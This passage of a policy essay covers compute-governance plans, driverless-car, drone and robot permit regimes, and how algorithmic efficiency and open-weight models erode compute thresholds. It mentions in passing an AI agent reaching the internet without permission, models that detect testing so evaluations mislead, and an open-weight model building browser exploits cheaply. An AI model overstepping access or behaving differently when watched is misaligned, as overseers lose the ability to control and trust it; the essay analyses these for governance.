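Inspections can reveal a violation, but somebody then has to act on it. OpenAI, for example, missed warnings before the July breach. Suppose American inspectors find in 2034 that a Chinese training run exceeded the ceiling by 5 per cent. If the president accuses China, both countries may halt each other's data centres and cause a recession a month before an election. The president would therefore have a strong reason to accept China's explanation that a meter was faulty. Sensors cannot show whether an official interpreted the evidence honestly.

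Plan A's main protection is that either country can act alone, so one dishonest government cannot block enforcement. This fails if both governments prefer to ignore violations, for example because both have let their own companies exceed the ceiling. Publishing the size of training runs would help, since outsiders could then notice a violation and embarrass the governments. AI 2040 also expresses hope that AI forecasters will advise voters and leaders, and that reliable lie detectors will arrive in the late 2030s. But the two governments would have to enforce the deal for years before those detectors existed.

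### If the deal collapsed

Semafor calls the cooperation that Plan A requires "a bit like a fairy tale". According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and thinks the risk of catastrophe would be about 15 per cent even if governments carried it out. Alexander does not expect politicians to consider it before 2028 or 2029, but he wants a detailed plan ready for when a crisis makes them look for one.

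If the deal collapsed partway through, the result could be worse than if it had never begun. Should cooperation between the United States and China break down in 2034, each would have far more chips and robots than today, models as capable as gifted humans, and the published research of every leading company. A race from that point could be much faster than the one the deal had prevented, and dozens of companies could join it. Each country's power to halt or destroy the other's chips is supposed to prevent such a race, and the cap on robots would slow any attempt to rebuild the chip factories afterwards. Both protections would have to work after cooperation had broken down. A country could also seize the monitored chips under MIRI's treaty, but the number of chips and the ability of the models would not have grown as much by then. Plan A accepts the greater risk because it judges that a long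 halt with little economic growth would lose political support sooner.

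## Permits for AI that moves: driverless cars, drones and robots

Plan A would limit how many robots a country may have. Existing laws on AI-steered machines mostly control who may operate them, which roads or airspace they may use, and what operators must do after an accident. Driverless cars have the most developed rules, because thousands of them already carry passengers in ordinary traffic. California's rules are among the most detailed, and its regulators have twice removed a leading company's cars from some or all of the state's roads.

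### How a driverless car gets a permit

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). It must first test the cars with a safety driver who can take the wheel, and then with nobody at the wheel. It can apply for a deployment permit, which lets it offer the cars to the public, only after completing both stages. The rules adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles at each testing stage, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The requirement is 500,000 miles for heavy trucks, which California had previously barred from driving themselves.

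Few companies reach the last stage. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver and six with a permit to test without one. Only three had ever received a permit to deploy cars without a human driver, and one of them, Cruise, had lost it.

Fifty thousand miles, about what an American driver covers in four years, is far too little to measure how often a car kills someone. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. At that rate, the chance of no deaths in 240 million miles is e^-3, or about 5 per cent, so a company would need about that many miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers. Test mileage can reveal only common faults, so the DMV also requires a safety case covering the hardware, software and operations. A draft of the rules let the department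 consult outside experts about the safety case, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. Under OpenAI's proposal for AI training, by contrast, the company's own managers would review the safety case.

Each permit also covers an operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions in which the cars may drive. Waymo, a sister company of Google, received California's first permit to test without a driver in October 2018. Its cars could drive day and night, in fog and light rain, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles an hour, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). They had to stay within parts of Palo Alto, Mountain View and three neighbouring towns.

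A taxi service needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates hired passenger transport, as well as the DMV's permission. In November 2025 the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could drive, but the company still needed the commission's approval to carry passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A company that only delivered groceries would not need a passenger permit.

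The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve new models before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates defects, can order recalls, and requires reports of crashes that involve automated driving. It can act quickly once a car is in use. For example, it opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin, Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

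California's new rules also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless vehicles during a fire or a shooting by sending an electronic message. Each company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes and keep others out until the emergency ends. Few other laws let an official order AI-driven machines out of a place at such short notice.

In 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver, as Jacobs recounts in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. Since 1 July 2026 officers in the state have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). If the company cannot fix the fault, the DMV can restrict, suspend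 or revoke its permit, which is a much greater threat to a company with thousands of cars than a traffic fine.

Companies must now report system failures, hard braking and cars that stop and cannot continue, as well as collisions. These reports replace an annual count of how often the self-driving system disengaged during testing. The new data should give the DMV more warning of a serious accident, if companies report it honestly.

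### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in 2023. That August the utilities commission let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated, and the company agreed.

On the night of 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

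Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention that it had moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise said at the time that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video but had internet problems. Nobody from Cruise told the officials at the meeting about the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

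On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect. It said that Cruise's vehicles were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information, either of which was grounds for suspension under its regulations. Cruise could still test in California with safety drivers. The DMV had no authority outside California, but two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars throughout the country.

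NHTSA had not issued Cruise a permit, so it had none to withdraw. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. It also paid $112,500 over its dealings with the utilities commission and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. The payments totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024.

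The DMV had strong power to suspend, but it depended on the company for the video and discovered the omission because a second agency knew more. Dividing authority among several regulators creates extra work for companies, but in this case it also made a misleading account harder to sustain. Requiring companies to hand over all sensor data within a day of any serious injury would be a more reliable protection than a chance conversation between officials.

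### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The following spring, some of its cars drove past ramp closures and into construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the cars were back on freeways in July.

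The repairs did not fully work. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

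Waymo's taxis can still use ordinary streets in California, and the company can still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. This is a much narrower penalty than Cruise received. The April 2026 rules expressly let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions, so the agency can now order the kind of reduction it had to request from Cruise in August 2023. A regulator that can stop one dangerous activity may act sooner than one that can only warn a company or shut it down.

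The DMV did not make its order public until 17 November. Waymo has also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. The DMV has set no date for lifting the ban. It wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and Waymo will supply that evidence. Because one repair has already failed, the DMV would have good reason to run its own test on a closed road with cones, workers' vehicles and police cars.

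Waymo claims that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, even though accidents involving its cars in the city tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. But a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still have a dangerous fault. Unlike one human driver's mistake, a software fault may affect every Waymo running that software, as when three of them ignored a row of cones in one closure.

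The incidents also show that operational design domains are hard to define in advance. Officials can draw roads on a map and write speed limits into a permit, but a lane that is open at noon may be full of workers at midnight. The car's software has to recognise from signs, cones and flashing lights that the lane is now off limits, and requiring this ability in a permit does not ensure that the car has it.

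### Britain's responsible company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised self-driving entity legally responsible for each authorised vehicle's driving system and for keeping that system compliant. If a delivery firm bought a self-driving van, this entity would normally be the van's manufacturer or software developer rather than the firm.

The Act distinguishes two kinds of journey. In the first, a "user-in-charge" sits in the vehicle and may have to take over when the system signals, but is not responsible for how the vehicle drives while the system is engaged. In the second, nobody on board needs to be ready to drive. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* explains that a licensed operator then takes on duties such as overseeing the journey. If a van with no user-in-charge ran a red light because of a software fault, investigators would examine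 the role of the authorised entity, or that of the operator if the van broke down in a tunnel and nobody responded.

The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they require. This offence would have suited the Cruise case, where the DMV could suspend the company's permits for misrepresentation but federal prosecutors had to rely on a general law against false records.

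The government must set a safety standard at least equal to a "careful and competent" human driver. Clinch and Chamberlayne explain in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that this is higher than the standard of the average driver, who may be tired or distracted. The draft principles describe driving behaviour rather than set numerical targets. In a case like Waymo's, a company could meet a target for crashes per million miles while its cars occasionally entered construction sites, but no careful driver does that repeatedly. A behavioural standard is less precise, though, and companies will want to know how many mistakes a regulator will tolerate.

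Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at the British firm Stewarts, criticise the draft for not expressly covering cyber security, data collection or monitoring. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the trade body techUK supports the draft but asks the government to publish a map of where other rules deal with such concerns. An attacker who took over a fleet's update system could affect thousands of careful and competent vehicles at once, so a separate rule on such attacks has to be in place before the vehicles are on the road.

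Britain does not yet have the full system. By mid-October 2026 the consultation on the safety principles had closed, but Parliament still had to approve a final version. The government expected to consult on the wider framework around the turn of the year and to put the whole Act into effect in 2027. Questions about insurers' access to vehicle data also remained open, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Wayve and Uber already offer human-supervised autonomous taxi rides in London, according to Wilson's *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (2026).

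### Drones beyond the operator's sight

In the United States, a commercial drone operator must normally keep the drone in view and hold a pilot certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants exceptions case by case, a process that Crassidis says has fallen behind the industry in *Drone Use Is About to Soar as FAA Scraps Line-of-Sight Rule*. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight (FAA, 2025).

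Under the FAA's proposed rules, drones would operate from designated sites with controlled access and fly at or below 400 feet, and the FAA would have to approve the area of each operation, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Companies doing lower-risk work, such as delivering packages with drones of up to 55 pounds, could get a permit, while riskier operations would need a certificate. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) notes that permits would also limit the size of a company's fleet.

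The same drone would face stricter limits over a city centre than over a farm. According to Pillsbury, the FAA would sort land into five categories by population density. A company with only a permit could fly over the three least dense categories, but it would need a certificate to fly over the other two. Neither permit holders nor certificate holders could fly over large open-air gatherings such as concerts.

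The proposal does not create a certificate for individual pilots, because the FAA expects automation to do most of the flying. Staff would supervise the system and intervene if necessary, according to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). The operating company would have to train them and would be responsible for complying with the rule. Like the British Act, the proposal moves responsibility from the person nearest the controls to an organisation.

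The most disputed provision is about who must give way. Crewed aircraft now have absolute right of way over drones. Under the proposal, an aircraft that did not broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to yield to a drone, though not near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. A drone cannot easily avoid an aircraft it does not detect, but the pilot of an old aeroplane may not see a small drone either. The FAA reopened the consultation on this question in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

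Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final Part 108 rule. On 3 December, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since July, according to Ryan (2026), *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

| Question | Driverless cars in California | Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain | US drones under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
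| Who is responsible? | The manufacturer with the permit | The authorised self-driving entity, and a licensed operator if no user-in-charge is on board | The operating company |
| What limits its movement? | Permitted roads, speeds, weather and hours | The terms of the vehicle's authorisation | A height limit, an approved area and population density |
| What must the company show? | Test mileage and a safety case | Driving as safe as that of a careful and competent human | Compliance with requirements that increase with risk |
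| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Act passed, with full operation due in 2027 | Final rule under review |

### Delivery robots and humanoids

Delivery robots that travel on pavements are usually too small and slow to fall under the rules on cars. The United States has no general federal permit for which pavements they may use, and states and cities have filled much of the gap. Virginia passed the first state law on these robots in 2017, and many other states followed. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots that weigh up to 550 pounds unloaded to travel at up to 12 miles an hour in pedestrian areas and 25 on roads. San Francisco was far more cautious, and in 2017 limited the whole city to nine robots, with no more than three per company and a top speed of 3 miles an hour.

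The European Union lets its member states decide whether robots may use pavements. Estonia, for example, legalised delivery robots in 2017. EU law concentrates on whether a machine is safe to sell. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will cover autonomous mobile machines, and some safety components that use machine learning will need an assessment by an outside body. A manufacturer could comply with this regulation and still need local permission to put its robot on a street.

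China has relied heavily on local trials, which let officials learn from a limited area before they extend permission. In 2021, Beijing began issuing identification codes to unmanned delivery vehicles in a designated district, which let companies including JD.com and Meituan legally use the roads there. Other cities have their own schemes, so a company may have to satisfy different rules in each city.

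None of the three appears to have a general permit governing where humanoid robots may walk. Product safety, workplace and liability laws still apply. A US factory owner, for example, must protect workers from a dangerous humanoid even though the federal workplace regulator has no standard specifically for robots. China's industry ministry has encouraged the development of humanoids and organised work on technical standards. Industry bodies in Shanghai published guidelines in 2024 that call for humanoids to protect human safety and dignity, but these are not a licensing law.

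Existing legal categories fit humanoid robots badly. Many US delivery-robot laws cover devices designed mainly to carry goods, so a humanoid might qualify while taking a parcel to a customer but not while walking back empty-handed to clean an office. Lawmakers have had little reason to settle such questions because most humanoids work in factories and laboratories, where the owner controls who comes near them. Lawmakers will have more reason if many humanoids start working in homes and shops.

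An off switch for a humanoid also needs careful design, because a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. Cutting the power to a fixed robot arm usually makes it safe, particularly if brakes hold the arm in place. The people writing standards for humanoids therefore have to decide when a robot should freeze, sit down or step away from a person before its motors stop. Cruise's car had a similar problem. It pulled over, which is a sensible response to many faults but was a terrible one with a woman under the car.

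### On board or in a data centre

A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 27.8 metres a second. If it had to send its images to a data centre and wait 0.1 seconds for a reply, it would travel 2.8 metres before it could respond. An attentive human driver often takes longer than that to react, so a short, constant delay might be tolerable in some circumstances. An interrupted connection would not be, because the car would travel 83 metres in three seconds without a signal.

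This is why driverless cars carry the chips and software they need to steer and brake. A data centre could do more of the planning for slower machines, such as a delivery robot that moves at 6 kilometres an hour and covers only 17 centimetres in 0.1 seconds. But the robot would still need a way to stop by itself if it lost the connection.

A humanoid robot can split its computing between two models. Helix, a system that the US robot maker Figure announced in 2025, uses a large model to interpret scenes and instructions seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller one to control the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Figure runs both on the robot, but another manufacturer could run the larger model in a data centre and keep the smaller one on board.

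Where the model runs determines which regulators can stop it. If it runs in a data centre, an order to that data centre can affect every robot it serves. This makes a large fleet easier to halt, but a technical fault or an attacker could also halt the whole fleet. Closing a data centre will not stop a robot that carries its model on board, so officials need the fleet's operator to send a command, or police need a way to disable the machine in the street. California requires companies to give emergency crews access to a manual override, which works even if the network is down.

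Remote staff also help driverless cars. A remote driver steers the vehicle, while a remote assistant gives the software information or suggests a route but does not drive. A remote driver needs a fast, reliable connection, but an assistant can take a few seconds to reply if the car is waiting safely. California's 2026 rules set training and licensing standards for both.

Human help can run short when many cars need it at once. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled and blocked junctions. The company later said that its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from staff, and that the power cut caused a surge of requests. If 1,000 cars each sent one request at the same time, and 50 assistants took 30 seconds to answer each one, the last car would wait ten minutes. State Senator Dave Cortese's Senate Bill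 1246 proposed a limit on how many vehicles one remote operator could monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. A limit based on normal traffic would help on most days, but companies also have to plan for widespread traffic light failures.

### What other AI systems could borrow

Staged permits would suit many AI agents. An agent that handles a company's payments could first propose transactions for a person to approve. It could then act alone in a test system with no real money, and later make small payments with a daily limit. Its equivalent of an operational design domain would be a list of accounts, tools, spending limits and hours. The company would have to show evidence from one domain before the regulator allowed a larger one, as with Waymo's expanding map.

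Reports of near misses would be useful too. California now collects data on hard braking and system failures because a fault may appear many times before it injures someone. AI developers could likewise report each time an agent reaches the internet without permission, as OpenAI's did in May 2026, even if it causes no harm.

Partial suspension may be the most useful idea to copy. Waymo lost access to freeways but kept its business on ordinary streets. A regulator could similarly bar an AI system from running code or making payments but let its developer keep offering a chatbot. The developer would have a strong incentive to fix the fault, and customers who used only the chatbot would lose little.

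But California can enforce its ban because Waymo controls the fleet and anyone can see one of its cars on a freeway. A program running on a forbidden server, by contrast, may look like any other program. Permits would therefore work much better for a service that runs in its developer's data centres than for an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

The evidence for a permit would also be weaker for a software agent than for a car. A car has a fixed body and a few controls, and a regulator can list most of the situations it should handle. After a car has driven 50,000 miles on California roads, officials can predict something about its next 50,000 on similar roads. An agent that has processed 50,000 invoices safely may behave very differently when someone asks it to find flaws in a bank's software, and a new tool can immediately change what the agent can do. Some advanced models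 also detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not predict their behaviour afterwards.

Regulators have a reasonably clear idea of good driving from the highway code and more than a century of case law, but no comparable code covers all the tasks that general AI systems perform. Officials could start with narrower permits for uses that already have professional standards, such as one for moving money and another for controlling a power plant. A developer would need several permits for one model, but each would rest on evidence about a particular use.

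Humanoids running general-purpose models will make it unclear which of the two kinds of permit applies. California's law on autonomous vehicles covers technology built into the vehicle. If a humanoid drove an ordinary car, the robot would have no driver's licence and the car would have no driverless permit. The state could ban this fairly easily, but writing a permit for the robot's other work would be harder, because the same machine might stack shelves in the morning, look after a child in the afternoon and download a new skill overnight.

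## How long controls tied to computing power can last

The November export rule, MIRI's treaty and Plan A all assume that a dangerous AI system needs many chips in a few places. The largest general-purpose models do need them today, but some specialised models never have. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). One H100 chip could perform that many in 28 hours. Pilz and his co-authors warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon, though they expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

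Even for those models the assumption is getting weaker, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability.

### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Better model designs and training methods improve it, and many estimates also count the gains from better data. The standard figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who found that the training compute needed for a fixed capability fell about threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two similar figures, including a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

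Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average for three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta had trained each family with one recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

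That figure is very uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that had used the least compute so far to reach each level of capability. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year, and it forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Developers who are catching up can copy known methods and train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities for 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. But somebody had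 to train the original first, so the catch-up rate measures how quickly an existing ability can spread, not how soon a new one will arrive.

The Epoch AI essay estimates that overall training efficiency improves by a factor of about 10 a year, probably between 2 and 50, but cautions that the data are thin. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and perhaps a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that monthly gain would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year.

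The table below applies four of these rates to the 10^26 threshold that President Biden set in October 2023.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10^26 task needs only 10^24 | Threshold needed in October 2026 to catch the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 2 years | 10^23 |
| 20 times | 1.5 years | 1.3 × 10^22 |

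At full rated speed, the 758 H100s that trigger the November export rule would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, but only 15 days to perform 10^24.

Existing FLOP thresholds are already becoming outdated. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023, and that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while the original GPT-4 scores 126. The EU presumes systemic risk starting at 10^25 operations, so the presumption covers GPT-4 but not the much more capable Kimi K2.5, although the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Kimi K2.5 also scores about the same as Grok 4, which may have taken 86 times as much compute to train, but Epoch AI labels its Grok 4 figure speculative.

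A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but it would have to choose a rate when the experts' ranges run from almost nothing to a hundredfold or more. Each cut would also subject many smaller developers to the controls.

### Who gets a new ability first

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. This helps large and small spenders alike, so the largest spenders tend to reach each new ability first.

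Suppose a leading company trains a model with 10^26 operations, while a small laboratory can never afford more than 10^24. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the laboratory can match that model after 4.2 years. But compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the leader uses 5 × 10^26 operations a year later, the laboratory needs a 500-fold improvement to match the new model, which takes 5.7 years. The laboratory eventually gains every ability the leader has, but with a growing delay.

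Cheaper chips shorten these delays. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with threefold yearly algorithmic progress, that would cut the cost of a $100 million model to $1 million in 3.4 years. The paper concludes that inspectors must either watch ever smaller clusters or start by watching far more computing power than they need to.

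Regulators who watch a few big companies should get early warning of most new dangers, and Pilz and colleagues argue that this can address the most severe ones "at least for a time". But the leading companies' advantage is of limited use once followers have an ability that is dangerous enough. For example, a model that can break into a hospital's network still threatens the hospital even if a better model exists elsewhere.

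### Open-weight models a few months behind

The strongest followers are only months behind the leading AI developers. Some of these followers spend heavily on compute, and several publish their models' weights.

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

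The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in October. Britain's AI Security Institute found the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

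Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, since developers can tune models to them. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, the four-month gap Epoch AI estimated might be seven or eight months. Private benchmarks have their own bias, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts that may degrade them.

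Even a lag of eight months would be short compared with the years that a compute threshold might provide. The models are already useful to attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If a lag of six or seven months also applied to the models behind the July breach, anyone could download equally capable models early in 2027.

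### Why a location rule cannot recall published weights

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, they are in its data centre, where a licence, a guard or a slow network connection can keep them there. Suppose officials discover four days after publication that the model can design a dangerous virus. The officials can order Hugging Face to remove the file and tell cloud companies not to run it. But people in dozens of countries may have copied it by then, and any of them can pass it on. Pilz and colleagues call such spread irreversible.

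A rule about where chips may be kept would still make the model harder to run. For example, the 16-chip limit in MIRI's treaty would rule out a large private operation, but not a compressed copy on an office server.

A location rule can fully control a model's weights only before they leave the facility that holds them. Plan A and MIRI's treaty both act at that stage by restricting which new models anyone may train or release. American policy mostly doesn't act that early. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk leave out open models.

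### Many small sites and home computers

Someone who wanted to train a new model without a large data centre could link chips at many sites. Scott Alexander notes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1 per cent of a frontier model's scale, and that it used proper AI chips. Chips in different cities sit idle much of the time while data travels between them. If decentralised runs got no bigger, one could match today's frontier models in 6.3 years if efficiency tripled each year, or in 3.9 years if it rose sixfold each year.

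A well-organised group might do better. If 1,000 offices each kept 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's treaty leaves unmonitored, together they could perform 10^24 operations in about 17 hours, assuming the connections between them caused no delay. If slow connections wasted 99 per cent of their capacity, they would need 72 days. The treaty would forbid this, but to detect it inspectors would have to notice a pattern of internet traffic among 1,000 ordinary offices. For now this is a smaller problem than published weights, which provide a stronger model with no effort.

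Running a model at home is much easier than training one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less before. Epoch's 2026 scores fit that pattern. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion weights, scored 145 in February 2026, the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship of August 2025. Compressed to four bits per weight, a model of that size takes up 17.5 gigabytes, small enough to fit on some consumer graphics cards, which have 24 gigabytes of memory. This compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so the home version would probably score a little lower.

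No rule on data centres can cover home computers, and a rule on consumer graphics cards would affect millions of people who bought them to play games. But a home computer cannot run many capable agents at once.

### Limits on training and limits on running

The number of agents a cluster can run depends on the model. As a rule of thumb, producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. Suppose a model uses 10^12 weights per token and took 10^26 operations to train. A cluster of 20,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of rated speed could have trained it in about five months.

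The same cluster can then run the model. Chips usually work less efficiently during inference than during training, so this estimate assumes 5 per cent of rated speed. At that rate, the cluster performs 10^18 useful operations a second and produces 500,000 tokens a second, enough for 10,000 agents that each write 50 tokens a second. If one copy of the model occupies 36 chips, the cluster can hold 555 copies, each serving about 18 agents. On these assumptions, 2,400 chips could run about 1,200 agents, roughly the number that used the message board in OpenAI's July incident.

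A limit on training therefore does not restrict the 10,000 agents once the model exists. It does have the practical advantage that training is rare. A frontier run takes months, and an official can ask for a safety case before it starts. Inference is continuous and consists of millions of separate tasks, and an operator could spread the 555 copies across 555 buildings.

The amount of computing used is also a poor indicator of harm. If the whole $1,000 spent on one of the Firefox attacks had gone on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it would have paid for 500 chip-hours, or at most 1.8 × 10^21 operations. That is less than a fifth of the level at which supervision of training begins under MIRI's treaty. A hospital might use a thousand times as much in a month to summarise patients' records. To distinguish the attack from the hospital's work, a supervisor has to read what the model is doing, which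 raises the privacy problems that Lu found in monitoring cloud customers.

Limits on running AI models have the clear advantage that they apply to models that already exist. A cap on the number of chips held without monitoring could prevent an attack by 10,000 agents, though it would not prevent a single careful attack. The cap would also be easier to enforce than a rule about what each agent may do, because inspectors can count chips without reading what is on them.

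### Controls that only need to buy time

Defenders of compute governance can accept nearly all of this, because a limit doesn't have to last forever if governments and researchers use the delay well.

How long a training limit might delay a dangerous ability depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose the ability would take 10^28 operations to reach with today's methods, and a treaty caps training at 10^26. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could reach the ability within the cap after 4.2 years. If it improves sixfold a year, that would take 2.6 years. A cap of 10^24, the one in MIRI's treaty, would double these delays to 8.4 and 5.1 years. Each further hundredfold cut would add the same number of years but forbid more harmless work.

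The months before an open-weight model matches a closed one are also useful. A developer could let browser makers and hospitals use a new model to find security flaws in their systems before attackers have anything similar. But the Firefox result suggests that finding flaws isn't enough, because a published fix can show an attacker where to look. Software companies would also have to get updates to users much faster.

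Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls that overstated and points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Defense may be even harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

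Buying time is a strong argument for controls tied to computing power when people know how they would use that time. The argument is weaker for a danger that nobody has a plan to defend against, since the ability to cause it will arrive anyway.

### Does Plan A slow research enough?

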